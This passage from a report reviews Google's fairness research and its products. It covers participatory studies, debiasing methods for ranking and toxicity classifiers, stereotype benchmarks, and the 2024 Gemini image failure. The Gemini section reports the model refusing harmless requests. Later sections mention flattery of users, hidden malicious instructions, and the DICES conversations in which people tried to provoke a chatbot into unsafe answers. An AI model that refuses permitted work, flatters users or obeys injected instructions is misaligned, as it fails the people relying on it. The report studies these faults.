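The last result is surprising because fairness researchers often recommend measuring performance separately for each group. In the simulation, Black patients were less likely to return after a missed diagnosis, so fewer of the algorithm's mistakes were discovered. The algorithm appeared to work better for Black patients although it worked worse, and developers stopped collecting data from these patients too early.

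These figures are not forecasts, because the model represents no particular disease, the modellers had to estimate some of its values, and its behaviour depends on how they represented trust. It does show how a group-by-group measurement can be biased. In a later account, Martin uses the diagram mainly to explain the shortage of training data, although the participants had chosen to put treatment at the centre.

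### The Equitable AI Research Roundtable

The Impact Lab's roundtable gave outside experts direct contact with product teams. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes the roundtable's work since 2019. Members came from universities and from organisations such as PolicyLink and the Education Trust-West, and specialised in subjects including education, law, health equity and criminal justice. Google paid them for their time. Although its researchers also looked for lived experience, they chose people with professional expertise in equity, so the roundtable was not a cross-section of affected communities.

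Product teams presented their tools along with any failures they knew about. They asked which harms to expect, which to deal with first, and how a product might affect social equity more widely. In one session, a team wanted members to approve methods for estimating users' demographic characteristics so it could compare performance between groups. Members questioned whether people could trust a large technology company with such data at all. A team developing an image generator asked members to check its list of harms and judge how severe each one was. The members began by explaining the harms that marginalised groups already faced in areas such as health care, employment and policing.

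The sessions produced discussion summaries, datasets for testing models with difficult inputs, and a worksheet on equitable development. Smith-Loud and colleagues report that the roundtable gave developers access to a wider range of expertise, turned some technical questions into questions about values, and let both sides learn from each other. They list changes that teams may make afterwards, such as adding more varied data or dropping a harmful use, but do not link any to a named product.

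The evidence for these findings is weak. Smith-Loud and colleagues reflected on their own experience and session records. They did not compare products before and after a session, or with products that the roundtable had not discussed. Nine of the 17 authors worked at Google, and the other eight came from outside organisations. Roundtable members had no veto. Google's governance staff sometimes referred teams to the roundtable, but it had no formal place in the governance process.

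### South Asian viewers and artists

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues studied how image generators depict South Asian cultures. They recruited 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups and received the local equivalent of $300. Between the sessions, participants suggested prompts in a survey. The researchers turned these suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each through two of four generators, which included Google's Imagen and Parti. Each participant then reviewed pictures from four or five prompts.

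The participants described three kinds of failure:

- **Failure to recognise a culture's subjects.** The generators imitated Monet and Picasso but not well-known South Asian painters. A prompt for *Heer Ranjha*, a Punjabi love story, produced a man who looked like a king and left out the heroine.
- **Dominant defaults.** "A house of worship" produced churches. "South Asian family" produced what Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants saw as Indian clothing, and pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text.
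- **Stereotypes.** Peshawar appeared as a dusty street with a few rickshaws. A Dalit scholar, from a group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, objected that pictures of Dalit life showed poverty and dirt but none of its songs or celebrations.

The second kind of failure is easy to miss in a test that compares only Western and non-Western images. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants noticed India's dominance more than Indian participants did, so another Indian focus group would probably not have helped much. The study used too few pictures per prompt to show how often each failure occurs. Its participants all spoke English and probably came mostly from urban, upper-class backgrounds. The researchers call the study "community-centered rather than participatory" because they chose which pictures to show.

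Artists who used image generators had different concerns. At the workshops for their hazard analysis, Rismani and colleagues asked them who might be harmed while an artist works and who might be harmed by the finished piece. In *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (2024), Shelby, Rismani and Negar Rostamzadeh examined how artists themselves explained the generators' uses and harms. Some artists saw the generators as an artistic medium, others as an ordinary tool. They objected to engineers removing glitches that artists found useful, and to company policies that restricted what the models could do. They wanted more transparency and a say in governance.

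These wishes can conflict. A filter that blocks a demeaning image of a community may also block an artist who wants to criticise that image. Consulting both groups would reveal the conflict, but developers would still have to decide whose wishes to put first.

### Who gains from taking part?

Some South Asian participants doubted that better pictures would help their communities. One feared that easy copies of traditional art would push its makers further into obscurity, and another wondered whether it would be better to opt out.

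Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, develop this objection through an invented case. Thuy, a cultural activist in Vietnam, labels photographs for a technology company that wants its image generator to depict Vietnamese culture better. She receives a single payment, and the company keeps the data and the model. Her community may then have to pay for a product that its knowledge improved, if their internet connection is good enough to use it. Publishers may stop hiring Vietnamese advisers because the generator now seems accurate enough, and other people may use the more convincing pictures for impersonation or abuse.

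Dalal and colleagues still favour participation, but want communities to have more control over its results and participants to be able to stop a project. One of their examples of community control is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built its own speech transcription models and grants access to its data only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values and pass benefits back. The case they use to show how participants could lose out is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens.

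The South Asia study fits much of this description. Participants were paid once, and Qadri and colleagues report no arrangement that gave participants control over later uses of their contributions. Roundtable members had a longer relationship with Google, and some co-wrote its evaluation. People on the Data 4 Black Lives calls learned a method they could use elsewhere, which comes closest to what Martin calls "non-extractive" work. But Martin also wanted Google to be able to use knowledge of societal context globally, and does not say who would own the knowledge that communities supplied.

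*A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (Cooper, Horne and colleagues, 2022) examined 47 papers on technology projects that involved communities. Five of its seven authors worked at or for Google, including Lauren Wilcox of TASC. In 33 projects, researchers identified the problem themselves, though most had some help from the community. Only four papers described sharing control of data analysis. Seven projects produced results only for the researchers, and few papers explained how to measure benefits to communities. The review excluded research without community participation, so these figures describe some of the more collaborative work in computing. However, some projects may have done more than their papers reported.

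Cooper and colleagues argue that communities should help define the problem and analyse the data. Participants on the Data 4 Black Lives calls redefined the problem and helped shape the model. In the South Asia study, the researchers chose the subject and did the analysis themselves, though they hoped to share both tasks in future. After the 2024 reorganisation, *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* (Alla, 2025), which is listed on Google Research's site, identified eight gaps in participatory research on health AI that hold back racial equity.

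### Did participation change any system?

Participation clearly changed the research, giving the health model a different outcome and revealing failures that the image researchers might not have recognised. There is much less evidence that it changed working systems. The health model remained a simulation, and the South Asia study does not report that any developer altered a generator in response. The roundtable produced material for testing models, but its evaluation does not show what the tests found or whether anyone fixed the faults.

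Martin names one product, the toxicity classifier Perspective API, whose developers used SCOUTS's approach to structured societal context knowledge when preparing data and evaluating models. He does not say how much of that knowledge came from communities, or how much the classifier improved. Google could have tested the image generators directly by running the 120 prompts through later versions and asking South Asian viewers to judge the results, but none of these researchers reports such a comparison.

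## Which fairness methods reached Google's products and generative models?

Statistical fairness methods can reach products more directly than community research can, because engineers can add them to a model's training. Google researchers published two such methods in 2018 and 2019, one for text classifiers and one for recommendations. RAI-HCT was formed later and continued this work.

### Pairwise fairness in recommendations

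A recommender system selects and ranks the videos, articles or products a user sees. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked whether such a system ranks some groups of items too low even when users want them. If a social network did this to posts by one demographic group, that group would have less of a voice on the network.

The method compares items in pairs. Take two items that the system considered relevant to a user, who clicked only one of them. The system did well if it had ranked the clicked item higher. For items from two groups, A and B, the ranking is fair if:

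P(clicked item ranks higher | clicked item in A, other item in B, engagement z) = P(clicked item ranks higher | clicked item in B, other item in A, engagement z)

Engagement, z, is what the user did after clicking, such as staying on the page or buying something. The researchers compare clicks that led to equal engagement so that clickbait does not count as much as items people valued.

Suppose a system ranks three items from group A and three from group B. One user sees the order A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and clicks A1. Another sees A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and clicks B1. Each clicked item ranks above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is 40% in both cases. But compared only with items from the other group, A1 ranks above two of the three and B1 ranks above none.

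Click records from normal use would bias the measurement, because people tend to click what they see first. So for a small share of requests, the researchers picked two relevant items at random and showed them in random order in second and third place. They used half of the resulting pairs to train a new model and the other half to test it. The training included a penalty if the model was better at predicting clicks on one group's items.

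The researchers ran the test on a large, unnamed production recommender at Google. The group of concern made up about 0.2% of items. For pairs of items from different groups, the existing model was 35.6% more accurate when the user had clicked the item from outside this group. The new model reduced this gap to 2.6%, and users' overall engagement did not change in most live experiments. The gap for pairs from the same group grew slightly, from 14.9% to 16.7%. Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy on the other items, and the new model ranked the small group's items higher than their click rates alone would justify.

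This is good evidence that the method works on a real system, though Beutel and colleagues published only ratios and do not say whether Google kept the new model. The measure also misses any relevant item that an earlier stage of the recommender fails to select, because that item never enters a pair.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes one that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Words such as "gay" were relatively common in the toxic training comments, so the model had learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

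Counterfactual logit pairing changes how the model learns. For each training comment x that contains an identity term, a program makes a copy x′ with a different term. Training then minimises:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The first part is the usual penalty for predictions f(x) that differ from the human label y. The second part penalises any difference between the two comments' logits, g, which are the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities. The developer sets λ to control the weight of the second penalty.

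A probability p corresponds to a logit of ln(p / (1 − p)). The two sentences above therefore have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. If λ is 5, the pair adds 39 to the total that training minimizes. After Garg and colleagues trained a model with this setting, both sentences scored 0.14.

Changing the identity term in harmless comments from another forum moved the original model's score by 0.140 on average and the new model's by 0.002. Overall performance stayed almost the same. But for identity terms that the researchers had left out of training, the average change fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the method depends heavily on the list of terms used in training.

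A model trained to ignore identity terms can also miss some attacks on the people it is meant to protect, because some changes of wording should affect the score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Among toxic comments with identity terms, the new model missed 83 that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. The researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, the particular identity term mattered to whether the comment was toxic.

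Radharapu (2023) announced an open-source version of the method for other developers. In the demonstration, deleting a term that referred to women changed the classifier's decision in about 13% of cases before the treatment and 1.3% after it. Klu and Sethi (2023) replicated this setup at Google Research in *TIDE*, with much weaker results. With the original keyword list, the treated model changed its decisions slightly more often than the untreated one, by 0.37%. A larger set of identity terms reduced the increase to 0.08%. The benefit seems to depend on details of the training. Neither publication reports that Google used the method in a product.

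### Three uses in products

In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, published in January, Croak (2023) named three products or groups of products that had used her group's work. She gave a measured result for only one, SafeSearch, which filters explicit material from search results. She said research on counterfactual data augmentation had helped to reduce unexpected shocking results by 30%, especially in searches related to ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. In this method, engineers add copies of training examples, changing the identity terms but keeping the labels.

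An earlier Google post gives the same 30% figure but credits BERT, a language model that helped Search recognise whether users wanted explicit content. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Google's responsible AI team and a co-author of the pairwise fairness study, also discussed BERT with Reuters in March 2022. Dave's *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* applies the figure to searches about ethnicity, sexual preference and gender, while the Google post applies it to unexpected shocking results in general.

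Croak's explanation and the earlier one are compatible if engineers trained BERT on the altered examples. But none of these accounts describes the test, gives the number of searches or says how much the fairness method contributed on its own. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, data augmentation reduced the average change in score only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.127. It may work better for search, but the 30% figure isn't enough to show whether it does.

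The second use was the Monk Skin Tone Scale, ten shades that the group developed with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk to represent the world's range of skin tones. Croak wrote that Google was building it into product features, as part of longer-running work on skin tone in Image Search and on filters in Google Photos. She gave no figures on whether search results became more varied or whether the filters worked better on dark skin.

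The third was Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. SCOUTS gave Perspective's developers data from an experimental "societal context repository". The data covered terms for ethnicity, religion, age, gender and sexual orientation in several languages, and included whether a term has a negative connotation. Croak wrote that such data can significantly reduce unintended bias, but did not report how much bias remained in Perspective afterwards.

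Klu and Sethi tested a similar resource, a lexicon of 15,123 identity terms with notes on their meaning. Showing raters the identity group and connotation of terms in a comment raised their agreement about toxicity by 14%. Klu and Sethi also used the lexicon to add altered examples to a classifier's training data, and the resulting classifier performed best and most evenly across groups on artificial test sentences. These results make Croak's claim more plausible, but they come from classifiers the researchers trained themselves.

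Outsiders would have trouble checking Perspective for the same effect. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticise its operators for updating the models without version numbers or disclosure, so researchers cannot reliably compare a model before and after a change. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

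### Tests for stereotypes

Generative models needed different tests, because a developer cannot list everything a model might generate. Several RAI-HCT researchers continued the earlier work on bias in India by working on lists of stereotypes that developers could use to check a model.

Dev, Goyal and colleagues collected one such list from Indian students for *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023). They distributed 800 surveys through public universities in four regions, half in cities and half in suburban areas. They chose these universities because admission quotas bring in students from different castes and classes. Each student received 1,000 rupees and wrote down five to fifteen stereotypes they had come across. The 655 valid responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes, many about groups that earlier lists had left out.

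The researchers then tested four openly available language models with pairs of sentences, such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the correct answer is "neutral". If a model answers that the second follows from the first, it has probably used a stereotype to link the two descriptions.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, earlier regional lists | With the students' stereotypes added |
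|---|---|---|
| BART | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| RoBERTa | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| XLNet | 7.5% | 16.0% |
| ELECTRA | 8.4% | 14.0% |

For stereotypes about caste, the share was between 24.9% and 31.9%. The survey was in English and did not reach north-eastern India, and more than nine in ten participants were aged 18 to 24. Dev and colleagues warn developers not to treat a good result as proof that a model is suitable across the country.

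*SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) covered far more places by having language models, including Google's PaLM, suggest stereotypes. The models produced 80,977 candidates. The researchers selected the most distinctive and, for each one, asked three people from the relevant region whether it was a common belief there. At least one rater recognised 7,750 of them, but all three recognised only 1,171.

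With this list, ELECTRA gave stereotyped answers in 21.5% of tests worldwide, compared with 10.2% using an older list and 3.5% using random pairs of groups and descriptions. Another model, ELMo, gave the wrong answer for 42.7% of the stereotypes but also for 36% of the random pairs, so most of its errors may have had little to do with stereotyping.

Neither study tested PaLM or Gemini. Both used older, smaller models, and PaLM's role in *SeeGULL* was to help write the test.

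### Raters who disagree about safety

Jha and colleagues also asked people who came from seven of the regions but lived in North America to judge the same stereotypes. They often disagreed with the raters living in those regions. For example, two of the three raters in North America recognised the stereotype that Nepalese people are mountaineers, but none of the three raters in South Asia did.

Lora Aroyo and other researchers at Google and elsewhere studied how judgements of chatbot safety differ between groups of people. Their 2023 dataset, DICES, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 people rating each one. Most safety datasets have only a few ratings per item, too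 few to distinguish differences between groups from differences between individuals.

The DICES dataset keeps every safety rating along with the rater's demographic details, so a developer can see when groups disagree. Suppose 16 of 80 raters from a majority group call a chatbot's joke unsafe, as do 14 of 20 from a minority group. A majority vote would label the joke safe because only 30 of the 100 raters objected, even though 70% of the minority raters did. A developer who can see this split still has to decide how much weight to give the minority group's objections.

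### What Google reported about its own models

Croak wrote that Google had prepared model cards, data cards, responsible-AI benchmarks and analyses of societal impact for the language models PaLM and GLaM and the image generators Imagen and Parti. Model cards are short public summaries of how a model works and how its developers tested it.

In their 2022 paper, PaLM's developers tested how the model resolved pronouns in sentences about men and women in different occupations, and used Perspective to score the toxicity of its writing. Any remaining bias in Perspective against identity terms could distort PaLM's toxicity scores. Imagen's developers reported in their 2022 paper that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes about jobs. They gave these social risks as a reason not to release it to the public at that time.

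### The Gemini image failure

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, using a later version of Imagen. Within weeks, users were sharing generated pictures of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published an explanation the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users are all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for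 a white veterinarian, a Black teacher or people in a particular historical setting should get an accurate picture.

Critics, including Elon Musk, blamed the failure on Google putting diversity ahead of the truth. Raghavan's account partly supports this charge, since the historical errors came from an attempt to make the pictures more diverse. But Google was trying to fix a real problem. Imagen's developers had found a bias towards lighter skin, and South Asian viewers had described similar defaults in several image generators.

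Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, replied in *Time* that work on AI ethics was not to blame. She argued that developers who follow its methods work out in advance who will use a system, for what purposes and in what contexts. They would then treat a request for a historical scene differently from a request for a person walking a dog.

Garg and colleagues' 2018 paper supports her argument. They warned that changing someone's identity can legitimately change the result in some contexts, and that developers need a way to recognise those contexts. Gemini's tuning lacked such a distinction. Garg and colleagues had tried to build one and failed, because the model learned to ignore identity in toxic comments even when they applied the penalty only to harmless ones.

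Raghavan did not name the team that designed the tuning, and there is no public evidence that it was RAI-HCT. Google began to let users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers.

### Fairness in Google's reporting since 2025

Google's recent public reports give fairness much less space than Croak's review did. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual account of responsible AI, concentrates on severe risks from the most capable models and on agents, which carry out tasks for a user. It describes more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to make Google's systems misbehave. For Gemini 3, it highlights less flattery of users, better resistance to hidden malicious instructions and stronger protection against misuse for cyberattacks. The report does not discuss bias between social groups, though it mentions equity in connection with access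 to eye screening for Aboriginal communities in rural Australia.

The November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro has a similar emphasis. Its safety results cover violations of Google's content policies in text, images and different languages, as well as the model's tone and unjustified refusals. Unjustified refusals were one of the two faults that Raghavan described. The results are overall scores, so they do not show whether the model works less well for some groups or stereotypes them. Google may test for these problems without publishing the results.

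Political pressure in the United States increased over the same period. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It gave the example of a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers. Google sells Gemini to federal agencies, so it has a commercial reason to avoid another such failure.

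The order came after some of Google's own changes. In February 2025 the company dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups, citing its obligations as a federal contractor. In the same month it rewrote its AI Principles. Avoiding unfair bias, which had been one of seven separate objectives since 2018, became part of a sentence about testing and safeguards.

The timing makes political influence plausible, but Google has not said that it changed its fairness testing in response. In its 2026 report, Google attributes the new emphasis to the new risks that more capable models and agents bring. That could explain why Google added those subjects, but not why it left out bias, which the same models can still show.
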